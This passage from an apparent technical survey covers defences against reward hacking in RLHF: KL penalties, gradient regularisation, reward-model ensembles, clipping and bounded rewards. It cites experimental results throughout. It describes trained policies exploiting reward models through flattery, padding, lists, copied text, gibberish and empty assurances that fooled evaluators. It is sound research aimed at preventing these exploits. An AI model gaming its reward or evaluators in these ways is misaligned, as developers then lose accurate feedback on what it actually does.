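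The practical difference in RLHF was much smaller. A large reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the best $\chi^2$ penalty reached 16.94. That gap is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, although the $\chi^2$ runs were more consistent. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer without access to the true reward could not identify. They also found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack the large reward model itself.

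The case for changing the penalty is stronger when a system acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step to save money. Its actions stayed close to the starting policy's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on the change in actions, whether KL or $\chi^2$, failed to improve on the starting policy. A penalty on the change in the situations the policy reached cut the loss by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

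### Avoiding steep peaks in the reward

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy in regions where the reward model is accurate, rather than near the starting model. Their objective is the average proxy reward minus a multiple of $\|\nabla J\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change.

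The reasoning is that two very similar answers should get similar rewards. If the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so a sharp peak in the proxy probably marks an error. Penalising steepness pushes training towards broad, flat areas. The penalty is estimated efficiently by computing the gradient, moving the parameters a small distance along it, and computing the gradient again on the same answers.

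They compared answers from trained models of three sizes with reference answers to a set of general instructions. The largest model, with three billion parameters, won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. For the two smaller models, the gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was less than two percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the comparisons, so these win rates would not reveal bias in its judgements.

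Mathematics gave a more independent check, because the problems have known answers. A small language model judged the solutions during training, and the researchers measured accuracy against the correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy started at 37.5%. Without a penalty, it learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the gradient grew as the hacking began. A developer could monitor the gradient for such growth, although the penalty itself is a fixed rule.

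Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the KL penalty stays but the current policy periodically replaces the reference model. On a summarisation task, resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which no constant KL penalty matched. Resets helped two of the other three models and made almost no difference to the third. The researchers attribute the benefit to flatter regions of the reward, since the reward model's errors shrank along with the gradient during the long training between resets.

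The theory assumes continuous actions rather than words, and covers only errors that produce sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a region that is flat and wrong, where the gradient would be a misleading signal, though they did not see this in their experiments. Padding seems a plausible example, because a reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence produces a gentle slope with no peak.

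### Steering towards a target distance

The usual controller for adjusting $\beta$ during training comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who introduced it because runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. After each batch, it updates $\beta$ as follows:

$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right) \qquad\qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

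The clip function limits the error $e_t$ to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target KL is 6 and the policy's KL is 9, it has overshot by 50%, which the function cuts to 20%, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the KL stays at 9, $\beta$ doubles after about 35 updates. At a KL of 3, $\beta$ falls by 2% with each update.

The formula measures only distance from the starting model, so a shift towards clearer explanations and a shift towards flattery get the same $\beta$ if they produce the same KL. The controller also weakens the penalty whenever the KL is below its target, which encourages more drift even if the reward model has already begun to mislead the policy.

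Kwa and colleagues think a fixed KL target could be particularly bad if errors have heavy tails. A policy can then raise its proxy reward without increasing KL by making its exploits more extreme while using them less often or giving worse answers the rest of the time. Once the proxy reward is large, a drop in quality matters less. They expect, but do not prove, that the true reward will end up near its starting level.

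Controllers can also disrupt training in more ordinary ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run in which the reward began to drop midway because the policy had drifted so far that the growing penalty overwhelmed the reward. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces the distance target with a rule that follows the sign of its training signal. Exploits can also raise a training signal, so this rule would not identify them either.

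### Which exploits get past the penalty

A KL penalty can suppress gibberish that designers did not predict, but they need to choose a sensible value for $\beta$ or the KL limit, which usually requires some measure of true reward.

A controller that responds only to distance does little to answer the complaint that fixed defences do not update. Critics are also mostly right that these defences lack a signal of reward hacking. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers discarded any run that ended above a KL of 20 because, in their experience, such runs tended to produce repetitive reward hacking. KL is a usable but crude warning sign, since drift can also accompany better output. Ziegler and colleagues deliberately aimed for a KL of 10 when training a model to write cheerful text, and people preferred its output to the original model's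 88% of the time.

Whether the penalty stops a new exploit depends largely on how often the reference model already produces it. Turning a habit that appears in 10% of answers into one that appears in all of them requires a KL of only $\log 10$, or 2.3. Producing the string that Kwa and colleagues' search found every time would require about 1,340. The penalty is therefore very good at stopping bizarre answers but poor at stopping bad habits the model already had, such as the flattery in the three-answer example.

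Ziegler and colleagues saw such a habit when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles with a fixed KL penalty. The starting model sometimes copied from the source. After training, 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% of those in the news summaries were copies. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively, and the researchers suspect that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries truthful, so it was partly a real improvement, but the researchers had wanted a different kind of summary. Copying increased even though they were retraining the reward model as the policy changed.

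A coding mistake in the same project reversed the signs of both the reward for cheerful text and the KL penalty, so the policy sought the lowest-rated text while still staying close to natural language. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The text was fluent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

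## Combining several reward models

An ensemble changes the score itself, whereas a KL penalty leaves the reward model's mistakes in place and limits how far the policy can go to exploit them. The developer trains several reward models, scores each response with all of them and combines the results into one number. As in the three-answer example, this can remove the incentive for an exploit that nobody has noticed, as long as the models do not all make the mistake it relies on.

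### Twenty-five reward models for each task

One of the first tests came from Google. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each of the five into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

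The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks and, for the news task, from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other.

The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data but often differed in which new answer they scored highest. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of the largest models scored the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 40% of the time if they did not.

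Each ensemble had five members, taken either from five pretraining runs or from five fine-tunings of a single pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the members' scores in four ways: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two are cautious because they lower a response's score when the members disagree about it.

These rules need scores on a common scale, but ordinary training determines only the differences between a model's scores. If one member scored every answer 100 points higher than another did, its score would never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

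The table shows how often the answer chosen by an ensemble of the largest models beat an ordinary answer from the starting policy, according to a still larger reward model. The ensemble chose from 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate replies.

| Rule | Reddit, five pretraining runs | Reddit, one pretraining run | Assistant, five pretraining runs | Assistant, one pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
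| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on Reddit and 77.9% on the assistant task. Every ensemble did better, and using models from separate pretraining runs helped under every rule for combining their scores. The choice of rule mattered less, though the plain mean did best.

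Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly against the reward model. On the assistant task, with the smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score the larger model gave the policy. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when the policy was trained against a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five separately fine-tuned reward models. With the mean of five separately pretrained ones, which form a more varied ensemble, it fell from 1.75 to 1.22, less than half the drop in either other case.

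Even these figures may overstate how well the ensembles work, since the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to judge the largest models' results, ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

The researchers then looked for changes in the policies' writing and found five exploits that the ensembles had failed to stop. About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data contained lists, compared with about half of the policy's replies after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because leaving out details reduces the chance of errors.

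Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to answers with these changes. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, which reached 50% under only three of the five models when each was used alone to train a policy. A more cautious rule for combining the scores might have reduced them, but the researchers reported this analysis only for the mean.

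### Why an earlier test looked better

Shortly before, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles could practically eliminate the problem. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. Each ensemble consisted of five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, which usually had only 44 million parameters.

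An ensemble's rewards can be combined by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. One study compared all three. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the gold reward never began to fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

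Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

The way Coste and colleagues measured success probably explains much of the contrast. Their gold model defined quality, so if it favoured lists, filling answers with lists would have counted as an improvement. The flipped labels were also random, so they favoured no particular kind of answer. Human labellers can have consistent preferences, which every reward model trained on their choices may learn and exaggerate. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and checked the text for odd behaviour, so they could find exploits that a gold model would have missed.

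Training length may have contributed to the difference in results, since Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence. The results on cautious rules are easier to reconcile, because Eisenstein and colleagues also found that these rules did slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small. Weak reward models make more erratic mistakes, so a cautious rule has more to correct.

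### What averaging cancels

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, supplied a theory that accounts for both the gains and the failures. It helps to split the score from reward model $i$ into three parts:

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_i(x,y)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error that all the models share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is model $i$'s own error, which averages zero over many possible training runs. Taking the mean of $n$ models leaves $r^*$ and $b$ unchanged but replaces $\varepsilon_i$ with the average of $n$ independent errors, whose standard deviation is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Five models therefore cut the independent error to about 45% of a single model's, and halving that takes 20 models.

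Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if two policies are each optimal for a different reward function, the gap between their true rewards is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two functions on the reference model's answers. As the ensemble grows, its policy's true reward therefore approaches that of the best policy for $r^* + b$, the true reward plus the shared error, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there is no shared error, this is the best policy for the true reward, but otherwise adding members only brings the policy closer to the optimum of a faulty reward.

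A developer can't use the theorem to work out how many models are enough, because the constant can be huge. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, its worst-case value is almost five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also did not test the result on actual ensembles.

The difference between shared and independent errors explains why separate pretraining helped in the Google experiments. When all five reward models come from the same pretraining run, they share the quirks acquired in that run, and averaging cannot remove them. When each model comes from a separate run, much of this error is independent, so averaging reduces it. The models share any quirks in the human comparisons in both cases.

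Buying models from different companies would seem to be a better way to get independent mistakes, but it achieves less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

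$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 9$ and $\rho = 0.39$, the models provide about 2.2 effective votes. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, on a test in which models choose the better of two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does.

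*SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of model and prompt, and estimated that together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Switching family therefore helps more than rewording the prompt, but models from different families still share much of their error.

Giving several models the same instructions can also lead them to make the same errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, the three-model panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the incomplete rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts.

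### Why disagreement misses shared errors

If the members of an ensemble disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a natural warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much it can reveal. Suppose the shared error has variance $V_{\text{shared}}$, each model's own error has variance $V_{\text{own}}$, and all these errors are independent of one another. For $J$ models on a common scale,

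$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{J} \qquad\qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_{\text{own}}$$

where disagreement is the variance of the $J$ scores around their mean. The shared error appears in full in the expression for the ensemble's mistakes and is absent from the one for disagreement, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences unchanged.

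In an ensemble of five reward models, each with a total error variance of 1, the expected disagreement is only 0.08 if 0.9 of that variance is shared, but the variance of the mean's error is 0.92. If only 0.1 is shared, the expected disagreement rises to 0.72 and the variance of the mean's error falls to 0.28. A developer who chose whichever of these two ensembles disagreed less would get more than three times the error variance.

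Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. In the earlier three-answer example, all three reward models gave flattery 1.2. They would give the same scores whether flattery is worth 1.2 and the models are right, or it is worth 0.5 and each model overrates it by 0.7. Any statistic computed from the scores would also be the same, so only outside evidence or an extra assumption can distinguish the two cases.

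Good outside evidence is scarce for the open-ended questions on which RLHF is most useful. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as independent measures of answer quality. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly towards opposite rankings. When an independent measure is unreliable, its own errors also look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

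Changing the rule for combining scores made little difference in a test on school mathematics. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 problems. The attempt with the highest mean score was correct for 10% of the problems, and the attempt with the highest minimum score was correct for 10.8%. None of the alternative rules was reliably better than the mean. The model producing the attempts solved only 3% of problems, which left little room for a difference to show.

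### Four evaluators that failed together

A January 2026 experiment shows how shared errors can affect a long training run. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. An evaluator model read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

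As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

A repeat of the run used four evaluators: the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers. Averaging their log-probabilities gave a smoother reward, but accuracy collapsed again late in training. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

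Averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it only 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it about 31%. A single very low probability would have sharply reduced the reward, so the policy probably found solutions that no evaluator scored very low. Rentschler and Roberts did not report how much the evaluators' probabilities differed, which would have tested this directly.

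Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more than adding evaluators. When its instructions included the correct answer for 1% of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly during extended training. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. Correct answers are easy to obtain for arithmetic, but there is no answer key for whether a reply is too flattering.

### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble of reward models is a static defence if its members and combining rule never change, but it can still detect new exploits because the spread of its members' scores gives a signal for every response.

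Eisenstein and colleagues give two real assistant replies that show the limit of what an ensemble can detect. One was off-topic, and a single reward model scored it highly while the others did not. The spread in scores would have flagged this reply without anyone having to list off-topic replies as a problem beforehand. The other reply was long-winded and failed to answer the question, but every model scored it highly, so the spread would have missed it.

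Disagreement among reward models, which their average score hides, is also a useful signal over a whole training run. Coste and colleagues found that training a policy against the mean of several reward models nearly tripled the variance among them when the labels were clean, and increased it about 2.5 times when the labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw reward models' rankings diverge during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

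A rise in disagreement is hard to interpret on its own, though. Reward models may differ over an unfamiliar answer because it is an exploit or because it is unusually good. Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Disagreement is therefore more useful for choosing responses for a person to examine than for identifying exploits, and developers can use it to choose new examples for retraining.

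Training can also use disagreement between judges directly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model on medical questions with two language models as judges. Averaging the judges' ratings gave a score of 0.307 on HealthBench, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. The researchers then took the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges differed most and gave each one the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, so that it no longer pushed the policy in either direction. The score rose to 0.347.

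The improvement depended heavily on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the model scored 0.314 with no filter and 0.330 with a threshold at 30% of the rating scale, but only 0.273 at 35%. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using part of the benchmark on which they reported the final result, so some of the gain may be luck.

They also warn that the filter could discard cases in which one judge correctly detects a safety problem that the other misses. A minimum rule would lower the reward for such a response, whereas the filter gives the policy no reason to avoid it. The filter also doesn't help with biases the judges share. Each of four judges, used alone, raised the average response length from about 1,600 characters to at least 3,000.

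Penalising disagreement between reward models makes that disagreement harder to use as a warning. When Coste and colleagues used a variance penalty with noisy labels, the spread in the models' scores grew by only about 20% during training. Much of that limited growth reflects a real benefit, because the policy had less to gain from exploiting one model's errors. But exploits that every model scores too highly carry no such penalty, so they become relatively more attractive. A low spread at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that the policy has avoided them.

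## Clipping and bounding the reward

Ensembles try to make the score more accurate. A cheaper defence keeps a single reward model and limits how much any score can be worth. In the simplest version, hard clipping, the developer chooses a threshold $c$, counts every score above $c$ as $c$ and counts every score below $-c$ as $-c$. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, write the resulting reward, with the KL penalty included, as

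$$r_{\text{clip}}(x,y) = \operatorname{clip}\big(r(x,y),\,-c,\,c\big) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reasoning behind clipping and bounding the reward is that a very high score more often comes from an exploit than from an exceptional answer, so the policy should get no extra reward for it.

Reward clipping is older than RLHF for language models. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, because scores varied so much from game to game, and warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that in *Bowling* the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, because ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1.

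### What a ceiling removes

Suppose the reference model gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a good one 45%, an excellent one 4.9%, and a piece of gibberish that fools the reward model 0.1%. The scores are 0, 2, 3 and 8. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these shares:

| Ceiling on the score | Poor | Good | Excellent | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 43% | 13% | 38% |
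| 3 | 10% | 69% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | 66% | 7% | 0.1% |

A ceiling of 3 almost eliminates the gibberish, even if nobody knows that the gibberish exists. A ceiling of 2 gives good and excellent answers the same reward, and the share of excellent answers falls by more than half. A ceiling of 1 leaves the policy so little reward to gain that more than a quarter of its answers are still poor. The best ceiling is the score at which the reward model stops being reliable, but that point can't be identified from the scores alone.

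Experiments show the same sensitivity. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model under many settings and had GPT-4 judge the answers, comparing policies with answers of similar length. Some thresholds worked better than no clipping, but a threshold of 1 could hinder learning, and they conclude that the method needs careful tuning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends a loose clip combined with other restraints, because a few trials are not enough to find the best bound when the reward model and human evaluators disagree.

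### Clipping scores and clipping updates

People often confuse reward clipping with the clipping in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual RLHF algorithm. PPO computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the answer. If the answer did better than expected, PPO removes the incentive to raise its probability further once this ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2.

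This clip limits how much the policy can change in one round of training, but it doesn't change the score. The next round starts from the new policy, and a 20% rise repeated over 50 rounds multiplies a probability by about 9,000. Gibberish that scores 8 is still the policy's best option, but the policy takes longer to reach it. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that a smaller $\epsilon$, which slows the policy further, improved results by about 2.5 points at a given length.

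*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the problems that come from clipping updates. Replacing that clip with a smooth penalty reduced padding, but this result is not evidence against limiting the reward score.

### Diminishing returns

A hard ceiling treats a score just below it at face value and ignores everything above. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a smoother alternative, the log-sigmoid transformation:

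$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The formula follows from defining a good answer as one that a person would prefer to the reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer is good with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. The trained policy should favour answers in proportion to this probability, raised to a power that sets the strength of training. KL-penalised training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

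Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With $\beta$ at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a reward model probably can't measure it.

For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set the reference for each prompt at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 sampled answers. The transformed reward is nearly linear below the reference and soon flattens out above it. Using one fixed reference for every prompt gave worse results than no transformation, because Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt.

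The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At every KL divergence, training with the transformed reward produced better answers than training with the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a general-purpose PaLM 2 judge. It also substantially reduced two exploits that the formula doesn't refer to: formatting answers as lists, and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Adding a list gains an answer very little once it passes the reference level, but still earns nearly full credit below that level.

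### Preference As Reward

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor, so a very bad answer can still receive a huge negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue for a reward with both. Their first design principle is that the reward should be bounded. Their second is that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), drops the logarithm:

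$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

The starting model generates the $M$ reference answers. The reward is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference, averaged over the references. An answer that scores the same as its references earns 0.5. A lead of one point earns 0.73, three points 0.95 and five points 0.993, so increasing the lead from five points to ten adds less than 0.01. Ten references per prompt worked no better than one, but using none worked much worse.

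The main experiments built both the policy and the reward model on Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. The preference data were about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 43,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other defences, using DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to judge the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 for some of these defences, after one pass through the UltraFeedback data and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set. The starting model's win rate is set at 50%.

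| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clip to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaling between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR's advantage lies entirely in the first column. Every method, including training on the raw score, produced a policy of about the same quality at its best, but the methods differed in how long that quality lasted. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the KL penalty did not raise peak quality. A developer who could recognise the best checkpoint would need none of these defences, but recognising it requires a measure of true reward. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is eventually unavoidable and present PAR as a way to give developers more time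 to stop training before it happens.

A fixed ceiling on the reward helped in the same study where the clip failed, and lowering the ceiling helped more. The clip probably failed because its upper limit moved. The limit was one standard deviation above the policy's recent average score, so it rose as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Hacking began at a raw score of about 6 in these runs, and a limit that follows the policy can easily rise past 6. The adaptive clip did worse than the fixed ceiling because it adjusted to the policy's scores and had no information about whether the answers were good.

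Fu and colleagues also found that predicted preference stopped tracking the judge's win rates above about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points. PAR's slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum, so the policy has a fair incentive to push predicted preference into the unreliable range.

### Stability, longer runs and other models

Some of PAR's benefit may come from steadier training rather than from preventing exploits. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will earn, and very large rewards make that prediction harder and the policy's updates more erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that bounded rewards limit the variance in what the critic must predict. They also prove that the sigmoid has the lowest variance of any reward whose average equals the sigmoid. This shows that using the predicted probability is better than drawing random votes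 with that probability, but it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid to another bounded curve.

The paper's January 2026 revision adds more models and algorithms. When Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Llama 3.1-8B on the raw score, the policy first hacked the reward, and then the reward collapsed, while training with PAR stayed steady. The collapse is a training failure, because a policy that is successfully gaming its reward model does not lose reward. With Qwen3-4B, PAR made little difference.

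PAR's results were weaker still with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. On Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score, and PAR slowed the decline but still ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% to 81%. Dividing by the standard deviation probably undoes much of the bounding. If two answers lead their reference by five and eight points, PAR gives them 0.993 and 0.9997. GRPO then rescales that gap to the same size as any other, so the policy has as much reason to prefer the higher score as it would without the bounding.

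The longest comparison ran PPO for two passes through the data instead of one. The win rates of the next two best methods fell during the second pass, while PAR's stayed high. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one small model and one judge. Rentschler and Roberts saw a late collapse with four evaluators even though their reward had a ceiling. Their reward was an average of log-probabilities, which cannot exceed zero, the same ceiling as the log-sigmoid's.

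### Exploits that score like good answers

Bounding solves the heavy-tail problem because a few extreme scores can no longer dominate the average. The five answers in a million that added about 7.5 points in the earlier example could add at most 0.000005 under PAR. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents this, but the bound must apply to each answer. If the developer bounds the average instead, rare extreme scores can still push the average almost to its limit. The policy can then gain only by lowering its KL penalty, and its answers end up no better than the starting model's.

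A bounded reward combined with a KL penalty also limits how much more common training can make a rare exploit. Under PAR, no answer can score more than one point above another, so at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the odds of one answer relative to another can rise by a factor of at most 22,000. A string that the reference model would write once in a billion answers therefore stays rarer than one in 45,000, even if nobody anticipated it. Without the penalty, PAR doesn't provide this protection, because it never changes which answer scores highest. The survey by Wang and colleagues similarly concludes that reshaping the reward cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation and needs a limit on drift alongside it.

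Bounding the reward helps less against common exploits with ordinary scores. The scores in the three-answer example differ by no more than half a point. With the good answer as the reference and $\beta$ at 0.1, PAR cuts padding there from 92% of answers to 23%. It does so only by shrinking all the differences fourfold, because the sigmoid's slope near zero is a quarter. Keeping the raw scores and raising $\beta$ to 0.4 also gives 23%. If the developer uses PAR but lowers $\beta$ to 0.025 to restore the original strength of training, padding returns to 91%.

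*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows more generally that a trait spreads when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among answers with the trait than among answers without it. If flattering answers tend to score higher across the whole range, they still will after any transformation that keeps the scores in order. A bound can reverse the comparison only when a few extreme scores caused the difference.

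Bounding also gives up information that a better reward model could use. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in a simplified model that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm, and that ranking the best answers correctly is nearly enough for good training. If a reward model puts the best 20% of answers in exactly the wrong order, very strong optimisation leads the policy to answers better than 80% of the starting model's. A ceiling that gives the whole 20% the same score raises that to 90% on average, and ranking them correctly would raise it to nearly 100%.

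To improve the ranking of very good answers, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of them and add the distinguishing features to each prompt's grading rubric. On medical questions, a policy trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger model 21.7% of the time. A policy trained with rubrics refined on four varied pairs per prompt won 34.4% of the time. Both sets of rubrics produced rewards between 0 and 1, so the gain came from telling excellent answers apart, not from a change in the bound.

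## Watching for outliers inside the reward model

A bound limits the reward an exploit can get, but it depends only on the answer's score. Reward models compute thousands of other numbers to produce that score, and these can differ between two answers that score the same. Beigi and colleagues found that genuine answers and high-scoring exploits overlapped heavily in score but separated clearly in the reward model's internal representation.

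Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out in *InfoRM* to build a reward model that ignores irrelevant features of an answer. They then noticed that answers exploiting the model appeared as outliers in its internal representation, which gave them a way to detect reward hacking during training.

### Compressing each answer

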